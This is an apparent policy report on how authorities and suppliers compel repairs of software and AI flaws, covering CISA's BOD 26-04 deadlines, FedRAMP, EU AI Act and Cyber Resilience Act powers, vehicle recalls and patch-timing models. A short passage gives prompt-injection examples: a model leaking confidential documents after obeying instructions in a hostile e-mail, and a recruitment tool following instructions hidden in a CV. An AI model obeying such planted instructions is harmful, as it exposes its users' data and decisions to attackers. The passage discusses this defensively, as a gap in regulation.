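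Forensic triage is a quick search for signs that somebody broke into a system before the agency repaired it. It is needed because a patch would not remove an intruder who was already there. Three combinations in the table require it, all for catalogued flaws that give an attacker total control.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the procedure in CISA's guidance. The hours count from the moment CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue:

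1. Within 2 hours, the agency decides whether the flaw requires triage, calls in its response team and sets up communications that don't depend on the affected network.
2. Between 2 and 24 hours, the team saves the evidence it needs, starting with data that would disappear if somebody switched the machine off. It then installs critical patches.
3. Between 6 and 24 hours, the team starts to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or warn the attacker too early.
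4. Between 24 and 48 hours, the team looks for unauthorised access, stolen data, movement to other machines and any means the attacker left for getting back in.
5. Between 48 and 72 hours, the team writes a report with a timeline, its findings and recommended next steps.

The order matters because a patch often requires a restart, which clears the computer's memory and may erase traces of the attack. A team that patches first could meet the repair deadline but lose the evidence it needs for triage. The timetable also takes up the whole three days, so an agency that learns on Monday morning of a Friday evening listing has little time left.

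### Tagging, reporting and the three phases

BOD 26-04 required agencies to start updating their policies immediately and to adapt their repair procedures within 60 days. They must follow the deadlines in the table by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued.

The immediate phase already requires agencies to meet the dates CISA sets in the KEV catalogue. In August 2026 CISA could therefore require agencies to repair Langflow within three days, even though the full table would not take effect for another four months. The December date matters most for flaws outside the catalogue, which have no deadline under the directive until then.

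By the same date, agencies must continuously identify and tag every system they own that people can reach from outside their network. The tags record:

- the agency and the part of it that is responsible
- whether the system is in live use or under development
- whether it is public or internal
- whether it is a server, an application or a network device

These tags will help an agency find the owner of a vulnerable machine and decide whether the machine counts as exposed. None identifies an AI system or the model it uses, so the agency would still need bills of materials to find every chatbot built on a flawed framework.

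Agencies report their progress through the dashboard of the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme, which collects data from their networks for CISA. Agencies that haven't automated this must report on catalogued flaws by hand every two weeks. From December, they must report every seven days in a machine-readable format. Even with weekly reports, CISA might not learn that an agency has missed a three-day deadline until several days later.

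CISA also scans agencies' systems from the internet through its Cyber Hygiene service. The scans give CISA evidence that doesn't depend on an agency's own reports, but they can't detect flaws that are visible only from inside the network. Many agencies had blocked the scanners' addresses, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). The directive requires agencies to unblock the scanners, and to confirm their own lists of public addresses every quarter.

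### How the duty reaches suppliers

Contractors have to follow BOD 26-04 only if their contracts require it. The directive requires agencies to review those contracts and decide which need changing. If an outside company hosts a system, the agency has to list that system, ask for updates and make sure the company meets the requirements.

Rules reach cloud services more directly, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies them for government use. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new vulnerability rules would become mandatory for every certified service on 7 December 2026. It had planned to introduce them in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Most of the services certified under its older rules scanned for vulnerabilities once a month, which is too infrequent to meet a three-day deadline.

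A provider that isn't ready in December can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules. According to the notice, the wording could still change slightly before the final version.

The rules are stricter than the directive in one respect, which is that providers must assume an attacker can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary, so missing data can't justify a longer deadline. In other respects they are more flexible. A provider may miss a deadline for a catalogued flaw if it has valid technical reasons. It can also leave a flaw in place after mitigating it so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. According to FedRAMP, CISA has confirmed that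 providers who follow the rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations.

A company that sells access to a hosted language model through a FedRAMP-certified service will have to follow these rules for the software that runs the model. If the service isn't certified, each agency has to make its own arrangements with the provider.

Neither the directive nor the FedRAMP rules bind the makers of open-source components. Langflow's developers, for example, don't have to write a patch by CISA's deadline. If they haven't, an agency that uses Langflow has to find another remedy.

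### What happens after a missed deadline

SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that BOD 22-01 required agencies to report on catalogued flaws but didn't penalise those that missed deadlines. BOD 26-04 doesn't set a penalty either. CISA will send an annual status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB's director and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House.

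OMB can apply the strongest pressure. Section 3553, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, makes OMB's director responsible for overseeing agencies' information security. The director can use the office's budget powers to enforce compliance, for example by recommending less money for an agency's computer projects. But budget pressure is slow when attackers may use a flaw within a day, and a cut could make the next repair harder.

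Enforcement also depends on someone noticing when an agency misses a deadline or wrongly answers one of the four questions. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports doubts about who will check agencies' risk assessments after cuts at CISA. An agency that wrongly records an exposed server as internal could get weeks longer to patch it, although CISA's outside scans may catch this particular mistake.

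Cloud providers face a harsher consequence than the agencies they serve. A provider that ignores FedRAMP's rules will lose the certification it needs to sell to the government, while an agency that misses a deadline usually only has to explain why.

### Flaws that the table doesn't cover

CISA does not appear to have issued a directive specifically for AI systems. BOD 26-04 applies to the ordinary software in these systems, such as agent frameworks and inference servers, as it does to any other software.

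The table applies only to vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, which makes it harder to apply to flaws in a model's behaviour. Suppose a model leaks confidential documents when it follows instructions in a hostile e-mail. If nobody has assigned the flaw an identifier, the directive sets no deadline for fixing it. The agency still has a general duty to protect its information, but it must decide what to do and by when.

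An identifier would only partly solve the problem. The flaw could then have a deadline, but it could enter the KEV catalogue only if it had a clear remedy. Prompt injection often has none, even when attackers are using it. The agency would therefore have to treat the flaw as unlisted, which usually means a longer deadline and always means that forensic triage is not compulsory.

The question about public exposure also suits servers better than AI assistants. An agency might reasonably classify an assistant that reads incoming mail as internal if it runs on an internal network and strangers can't connect to it. But anyone can send it instructions by e-mail. With that classification, no known attacks and no way to automate the exploit, the agency could wait until the next upgrade to fix a flaw in the assistant.

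Ordinary software raises a related problem when no patch exists. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, criticises CISA's guidance for not addressing this case or attacks that begin before a flaw enters the catalogue. The directive partly addresses the lack of a patch by allowing an agency to remediate a flaw by shutting the system down. But it doesn't explain how to choose between a shutdown and a mitigation when the public depends on the service. In the guidance, CISA tells agencies with such special cases to contact it.

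The law would allow CISA to go further. Section 3552 covers any vulnerability or risk to federal systems, whether or not it has a CVE identifier, and an emergency directive can require any lawful action. CISA could, for instance, order agencies to stop a particular model from sending e-mail until its developer had dealt with a flaw. The order would have to name the affected model versions, and agencies would have to find them without the CVE-based scans and tags that BOD 26-04 relies on.

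## Who can order a repair outside the US government?

CISA's deadlines don't bind private companies, so a bank with a flawed chatbot may never receive an order to repair it. In the EU, authorities can order repairs under the AI Act, which covers AI systems and models, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products that contain software. In the US, the closest working example is the vehicle recall, which regulators already use for self-driving cars. Suppliers can also force a change without a regulator by switching off an old version.

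The table lists the EU powers. For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts.

| Power | Who has to act | Time allowed | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20: duty to correct a high-risk system | Its provider | Immediately | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 79: order from a national authority | The provider or another operator | 15 working days at most | Ban or withdrawal, besides any fine | 2 August 2026 |
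| AI Act, Article 75c: order from the EU's AI Office | Mainly providers of systems built on their own models | A "reasonable period" | €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus daily penalties | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 93: measure requested by the European Commission | The provider of a general-purpose model | The article sets no limit | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited flaws | The manufacturer | 24 hours for the first warning | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | 11 September 2026 |
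| Cyber Resilience Act: duty to supply updates | The manufacturer | Without delay | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | 11 December 2027 |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III includes software for recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

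A provider with reason to believe that its high-risk system breaks the EU AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. It must do so without waiting for an authority's order, and must also inform distributors and the companies that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

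This duty can cover a flaw in a model's behaviour that has no CVE identifier. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their output, so a recruitment tool that follows instructions hidden in a CV could be in breach. The provider would then have to address the flaw, but the Act doesn't specify whether a filter would be enough.

None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool for years without Article 20 ever requiring its provider to correct it.

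### Orders from national authorities and the AI Office

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe, can already order repairs. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes the procedure. An authority that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the EU AI Act, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a maximum of 15 working days. The operator must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, even though the order comes from one country.

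If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified under the Act.

Fifteen working days is long enough to add a filter or reduce an assistant's permissions, but usually too short to retrain a model. A provider with a flaw in the model itself would probably have to mitigate it or withdraw the system. The limit starts with the order, and the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation before it. Until December 2027 the authorities have fewer grounds for an order, because most of the rules that a high-risk system could break don't apply before then.

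The Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office supervises a model developer's own chatbot, while national authorities supervise a retailer's chatbot built on the same model, so a single flaw in the model could involve several authorities.

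The AI Office can order a company to comply by a set date. The company must explain what it plans to do and, afterwards, what it did. The AI Office can check that account by inspecting the company's premises, demanding access to its systems and appointing outside experts. However, the new rules don't require anyone to test the repaired system.

A company that ignores the order faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, that could be about €1.4 million a day. The AI Office can also accept commitments from a company and make them binding. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information.

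### General-purpose models

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to comply with its duties under the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also ask for mitigations if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. These powers matter most for flaws in shared models, because thousands of other companies may build on a single model.

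A "request" under Article 93 of the EU AI Act is close to an order, because the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for providers who intentionally or negligently fail to comply. The power to make these requests has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

A request goes to the model's provider and doesn't bind companies that have built on the model. Recalling a model with public weights would therefore do little about copies these companies have already downloaded.

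### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", such as smartwatches, apps and computer programs. It also applies to agent frameworks and inference servers that companies sell as products, but generally not to standalone cloud services.

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They use an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes each report to the relevant national response teams. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives three time limits:

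1. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of the attacks.
2. A fuller notification with an initial assessment is due within 72 hours of the same moment.
3. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a patch or other corrective measure becomes available.

The manufacturer also has to inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. This could help when a component is hidden inside another product. For example, if attackers exploit a copy of Langflow in a commercial helpdesk assistant, the assistant's manufacturer has to warn its customers, who may not know that the product contains Langflow.

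These deadlines apply only to reports. A manufacturer could take four months to write a patch and still file all three reports on time, because the period for filing the last one starts only when a corrective measure is ready.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. But manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Open-source stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that support open-source software for commercial use, have to report from 11 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The Act exempts them from fines.

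From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to correct vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where suitable, products must install updates automatically unless the user opts out, so fewer repairs will depend on customers reading an advisory. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in someone else's component must tell the component's maker and share any fix it has written.

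From the same date, national authorities will be able to order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a product with a significant cybersecurity risk. The time limit will depend on the risk, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Products sold before then are exempt from everything except the reporting duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The Act's fines also appear to start in December 2027, since only the reporting duty and the rules on assessment bodies apply earlier. For now, a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in the EU, but authorities can't yet use the Act to compel a repair.

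### How vehicle recalls work

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US. It can order a recall, but manufacturers usually start one themselves, often after NHTSA has begun to investigate. News reports then call the recall "voluntary", although the manufacturer has the same binding duties as if NHTSA had ordered it.

Part 573 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. The report identifies the affected vehicles, the defect and the planned remedy. The manufacturer then has to notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. It normally sends NHTSA six quarterly progress reports, which state how many vehicles it has repaired, how many it inspected that needed no repair, and how many it couldn't reach, for instance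 because their owners had scrapped them.

A 2015 law set the maximum fine NHTSA can seek for a related series of violations at $105 million, and the amount rises with inflation. But federal law generally doesn't stop an owner from driving an unrepaired car, whereas an aircraft with an overdue repair has to stay on the ground. Manufacturers therefore have to keep reminding owners who haven't had their cars repaired.

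A manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by sending new software through the car's internet connection. It still has to file the recall and report its progress, even if the update finished before the public heard about it. NHTSA gets a record of who received the update, but it can't tell from the number of completed installations whether the new software works.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

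In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. Autopilot can steer the car within its lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's warnings and checks might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It later counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

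Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the US. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended the steering function for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. Its first tests had raised concerns, and updated cars had continued to crash. By May the agency had identified 20 such crashes. Owners had to switch on part of the remedy, and drivers could easily switch it off again. A car could therefore count as repaired while some of the protection was inactive. The query was still open in 2025.

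The 20 crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, because it could have prevented others. But NHTSA had good reason to investigate, since some drivers could turn off part of a remedy that was supposed to keep them attentive.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns and operates the vehicles, so it can update them without waiting for customers. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo taxi had driven past a school bus whose red lights were flashing. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents, including one in which a child was still crossing the road. NHTSA thought there had probably been others, partly because Waymo's taxis were driving two million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*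 (2025).

The fault came from a rule Waymo had designed to keep its taxis from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could determine that a taxi waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the taxi would then drive on to get out of the way. The fault affected software from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November.

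Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November, before it announced the recall in December. Wilkins puts the number of vehicles at 3,067 in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Waymo's chief safety officer told the broadcaster KSAT that the company believed the updates had made its taxis better than human drivers at this task (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

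But the taxis kept passing school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five incidents after Waymo had assured the Austin schools of a fix, while Wilkins reports at least one after 17 November. The counts probably start from different dates. The schools asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused.

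A later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, a person in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. These are preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Correcting the original rule would not have prevented this error. Waymo also needed to improve how its staff answered such questions.

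In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the known incidents occurred after Waymo reported that the remedy was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet published a result.

Most incidents came after the update, but that doesn't mean the taxis got worse, because the faulty software was in use for only about three months and almost a year has passed since. Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to notice and record the violation, and schools were closed for part of that time. To compare how often the taxis failed before and after the update, NHTSA would need to know how many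 times they met a stopped school bus in each period.

EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo supports further talks about how recalls should work for self-driving software that changes over time. A recall identifies a range of software versions, but a later version can bring back the same behaviour for a different reason. NHTSA could miss the recurrence if it treated the case as closed once the old versions were gone.

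### What suppliers can force

A supplier can often act faster than an authority. If it hosts the model, it can retire a version by refusing requests to it after a certain date. In April 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from its API. That was an ordinary retirement rather than a security measure, but a supplier could withdraw a flawed version in the same way with much less notice.

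Forced retirement causes problems for customers. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT's menu, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after complaints. Advance notice gives businesses time to check that their applications work with the replacement, but it also leaves them exposed for longer if the old model has a serious flaw.

Suppliers can also force updates to software on other people's machines if that software depends on their service. In 2020, for example, Zoom required users to install a version with stronger encryption before they could join meetings. A model provider could refuse requests from versions of an agent framework it knows are flawed, but the provider would usually have to rely on the version number the framework sends, which an operator could change.

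A cloud host can suspend a customer's server if the contract allows it. App stores can remove a flawed app, though installed copies normally keep working. A phone's maker may be able to disable the app on the device.

Customers also have some power. A large buyer can make prompt security updates a condition of purchase, as the US government does for cloud services through FedRAMP. A small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The AI Act will help some small firms by requiring most suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Free open-source tools are exempt, so a provider that builds on one still has no supplier agreement to enforce.

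The main weakness of supplier power is that the supplier decides when to use it. It may keep a flawed version online because customers would object to losing it, or retire a sound one to save money. An authority can at least be required to give reasons and allow an appeal.

### Should an authority issue directives on AI models?

An AI authority modelled on the FAA would identify a flawed model or component and order everyone who runs it to repair it by a deadline. The best-known US proposals focus on the earlier decision of whether to allow a model to be developed or released. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers, audit them and require them to report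 incidents.

Such a body could press a developer to correct a model, since the developer would need a licence from it to stay in business. But it would have less influence over a company that had downloaded the model and needed no licence to run it. To get downloaded copies repaired, the body would also need the power to give orders to operators.

The case for that power is that most existing orders cover only one provider or product. If the same model is in a thousand products, authorities in several countries might evaluate some of them separately and never learn about the rest. A directive could describe the flaw once, list the affected versions and give everyone the same deadline. It could also cover flaws in a model's behaviour, which CISA's current table of deadlines covers only if they have a CVE identifier.

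The first objection is that AI systems have no approved design. An aircraft has a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety standards and gives the authority something to compare other aircraft with. Two companies can use the same AI model with different prompts, tools and permissions, so one may be in danger and the other not. A directive could describe the dangerous combination, such as a particular model version that reads strangers' e-mail and can also send messages. This would work for simple combinations but would be difficult if the danger depended on many settings.

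There is also no register of AI deployments like the FAA's register of aircraft. A hosted provider knows its direct customers and could pass an order on to them, though some of them will have resold the service. The AI Act's database of high-risk systems will mainly list products and their providers, not every installation. A complete register would be expensive and intrusive, so an authority might start with large operators and systems that can cause serious harm.

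Small developers would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. A large company can give the work to a security team, but a firm of three people may have to stop other work to test a new model in its product. The AI Act reduces its fines for smaller companies, and the Omnibus extended this to slightly larger ones, but lower fines don't reduce the cost of the repair. An authority could help more by requiring the model's provider to supply a tested replacement, or by publishing a cost estimate before it chooses the deadline, as the FAA normally does.

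Open-weight models are the hardest case, because neither an authority nor the model's maker could reach private copies. But an authority could order hosting companies to stop serving a flawed version, which the maker can only request.

These objections are much weaker for hosted models, where the provider controls the only copy that needs repair and usually knows who its customers are. Article 93 already gives the Commission much of the power it would need in those cases. A broader authority would be most useful for self-run systems, but it would also have the most trouble finding their operators and enforcing its orders against them.

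## How long should the deadline be, and do deadlines work?

A longer repair deadline gives operators more time to check whether the update will break something, but it gives attackers more time to break in. Operators also have limited staff, so a short deadline for one repair can delay another.

### How the risk grows with time

Suppose attackers break into an exposed, unrepaired system at an average rate of r times per day. If the rate stays constant, the chance that somebody has broken in by day t is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At r = 0.02, attackers have roughly a 2% chance of breaking into a given system each day.

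The table applies this rate to 200 systems. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real case.

| Deadline | Chance for one system repaired on the last day | Systems compromised if all repairs happen on the last day | Systems compromised if repairs are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6% | 12 | 6 |
| 14 days | 24% | 49 | 26 |
| 60 days | 70% | 140 | 84 |

A deadline sets only the latest acceptable day. An organisation that starts at once and works steadily through a 14-day period suffers about half as many break-ins as one that leaves everything to the end.

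The right deadline also depends heavily on r. If the 200 systems were inside a company's network and r were 0.0005, attackers would compromise about six of them in 60 days. That is fewer than they would compromise in three days among the exposed systems, which is why BOD 26-04 sets different deadlines.

Real rates are low until attackers have a working method, and can then jump within hours, as they did with Langflow's second flaw, when the first attack came 20 hours after the advisory. Because the systems are alike, an attacker with an automated tool might also compromise all 200 in one night or none at all, and the figure of 12 is an average over such outcomes.

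### The cost of rushing an update

Suppose one organisation owns the 200 exposed systems. It can install an update untested after one day, or test it for two more days and install it on the third. At r = 0.02, waiting for the test results in about eight more break-ins (12 instead of four). If the update has a 2% chance of breaking all 200 systems, and testing would reveal the problem, skipping the test breaks four systems on average. The organisation should therefore skip the test if a broken system and a compromised one do equal harm. At a failure chance of about 4%, the two choices would do equal harm.

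The average doesn't show how the losses would be spread, however. The untested update would work perfectly in most cases, but in one case out of 50 the organisation would lose all 200 systems on the same morning. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more break-ins on minor servers to avoid that.

The best-known example of such a failure is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack and regularly receives small files describing new threats. One of these files caused Falcon on Windows to read a 21st value when the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

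CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many could no longer start normally, so staff had to delete the file from each machine by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

In its August 2024 analysis, CrowdStrike explained that the program it used to check threat files had its own bug. CrowdStrike had also sent the faulty file to all its customers at once. Some customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind, but that setting covered only the main program, not the threat files. Although the file wasn't a security patch, an automatic patch with a similar fault would have spread the same way.

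### Staged rollout

The usual protection against a bad update is a staged rollout. An organisation updates a few systems first and watches them for problems, then moves on to larger groups. Petrunov (2026), in *Why the 72-Hour Patching Window May Be Too Long*, describes this process in the patching software of his company, Action1. The customer sets up groups, called update rings, and decides what an update must achieve in one ring before the software sends it to the next. The wait between rings is normally seven days, but a customer can cut it to hours or minutes for an urgent patch. The software still makes the same checks, but faults have less time to appear.

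The next table compares three ways of updating the 200 exposed systems, again with r = 0.02. It assumes that the effects of a faulty update appear within a day.

| Rollout | Average number compromised | Systems broken by a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 immediately | 0 | 200 |
| 10 immediately, 60 after one day, 130 after two days | 6 | 10 |
| The same groups, one week apart | 40 | 10 |

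The two-day rollout fits within a three-day deadline and limits a bad update's damage to ten systems. Weekly stages protect no better against a fault that shows up within a day, and they allow many more break-ins. They make sense for faults that take longer to appear, such as one in a program that runs only at the end of the week.

The first group should contain an example of each important kind of system. Organisations often start with unimportant test machines, but these may have different settings from the public servers. If a new version of an agent framework breaks only flows that use a particular database, the problem won't appear on a test machine without that database. The first group should therefore include a few public servers, which also need the patch most urgently.

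### PHP2Shell, October 2026

CISA gave federal agencies three days to repair the two PHP flaws together called PHP2Shell. PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, announced on 20 October that a critical patch was coming and released it the next day.

Attackers had already started by 17 October, when Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement. In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says attempts then rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

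Most of these attempts failed. On 23 October CrowdStrike reported that it had seen no successful attack, either in the wild or on its own decoys. According to MeriTalk's summary, the company explained that an attacker has to adapt the published exploit to the target's PHP version, application and supporting software. In the formula, r counts only successful attacks, so it can be very low even when there are millions of attempts.

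CrowdStrike's finding was soon out of date. On 24 October a researcher at the AI search company Perplexity saw attackers run commands on three of his decoy servers. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* notes that he had configured the servers to be easier to attack, so the attacks proved that the method worked but not that it would work widely.

Stronger evidence came from the security company Dream, which on 26 October reported break-ins at 25 servers in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The campaign began on 23 October, the day of CrowdStrike's report, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Its main targets were Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose administration pages run on PHP. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* reports that the attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240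 that might be vulnerable and broke into 24. The 25th server was an internal machine that they reached from inside a network. Palo Alto's research team says it has verified the attackers' tools and results, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

Attackers broke into 10% of the 240 firewalls in about three days, so r for this group was roughly 0.035 per day. If they had kept up that pace until the federal deadline on 29 October, they would have compromised about 19%. This estimate doesn't apply to ordinary websites, since the attackers chose this group and had built an exploit for it. Hacktron, a security company, wrote in early November that confirmed break-ins were still much rarer than attempts.

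CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalogue on the evening of 26 October and required forensic triage. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that the agency wouldn't describe the attacks but pointed to its rules, which count even failed attempts as active exploitation. CISA might therefore have been able to list the flaws several days earlier, based on Amazon's report. On 21 October it had urged everyone to install the patch, but that was only advice. The three-day deadline fell eight days after the patch and 12 days after the first known attempt.

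Outside the government, most of the patching happened before CISA's order. The scanning company Censys found that operators updated roughly 4.3 million PHP services on each of 22 and 23 October, and that the daily number then fell sharply. By about 26 October, Censys found a repaired version number on 11.2 million services and a vulnerable one on 32.5 million. It couldn't see the version of more than 60 million others. The counts are rough because some Linux distributions add a security fix to an old version without changing its number, so Censys would count a repaired server as vulnerable.

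Progress then slowed, and on 19 November, four weeks after the patch, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked it, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). The security company Check Point had found attacks on its own network gateways going back to 30 October, the day after the federal deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that some of these intruders used tools designed to destroy virtual servers.

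The early surge suggests that alarm about the flaws did more than the deadline to speed up repairs, at least among organisations that didn't have to obey it. There is no public count of how many federal systems met the deadline, and Greig notes that it isn't even clear how many use PHP.

### Do deadlines make repairs faster?

The most direct comparison comes from a 2024 study of 1.4 million organisations by Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. BOD 22-01 was in force at the time. Federal civilian agencies were 56% more likely than private organisations to meet a CISA deadline, according to The Register. Organisations overall missed 60% of the deadlines. If private organisations met about 40%, agencies would have met roughly 62% and missed more than a third.

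Bitsight also found that organisations took under 175 days on average to fix flaws in the KEV catalogue, compared with 621 days for other flaws. The Register treats this as a sign that the catalogue helps companies that don't have to follow it.

Both differences could have causes other than the deadlines. Agencies had to report their progress to CISA, which also scanned their systems from outside, and many have larger security teams than an average company. They might have patched faster than companies even without a deadline. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only if attackers are using it and a remedy exists, and such flaws get more attention from the press and suppliers. Some of the 621-day flaws may have had no patch for months, or may have mattered so little that leaving them alone was sensible.

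Missing a deadline can do harm. CISA disclosed in December 2023 that an agency had left a flaw in Adobe ColdFusion, a tool for building websites, unrepaired for more than three months past its deadline, and that attackers had used the flaw to break in. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a binding order doesn't guarantee a repair on time.

More recent figures are worse. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a complete repair rose from 32 to 43 days, CyberScoop reports. CISA used these figures to argue for BOD 26-04.

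These results don't prove that deadlines fail, since most of the organisations never had a binding one. The organisations also had more to fix, with the median one facing about 50% more critical flaws than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

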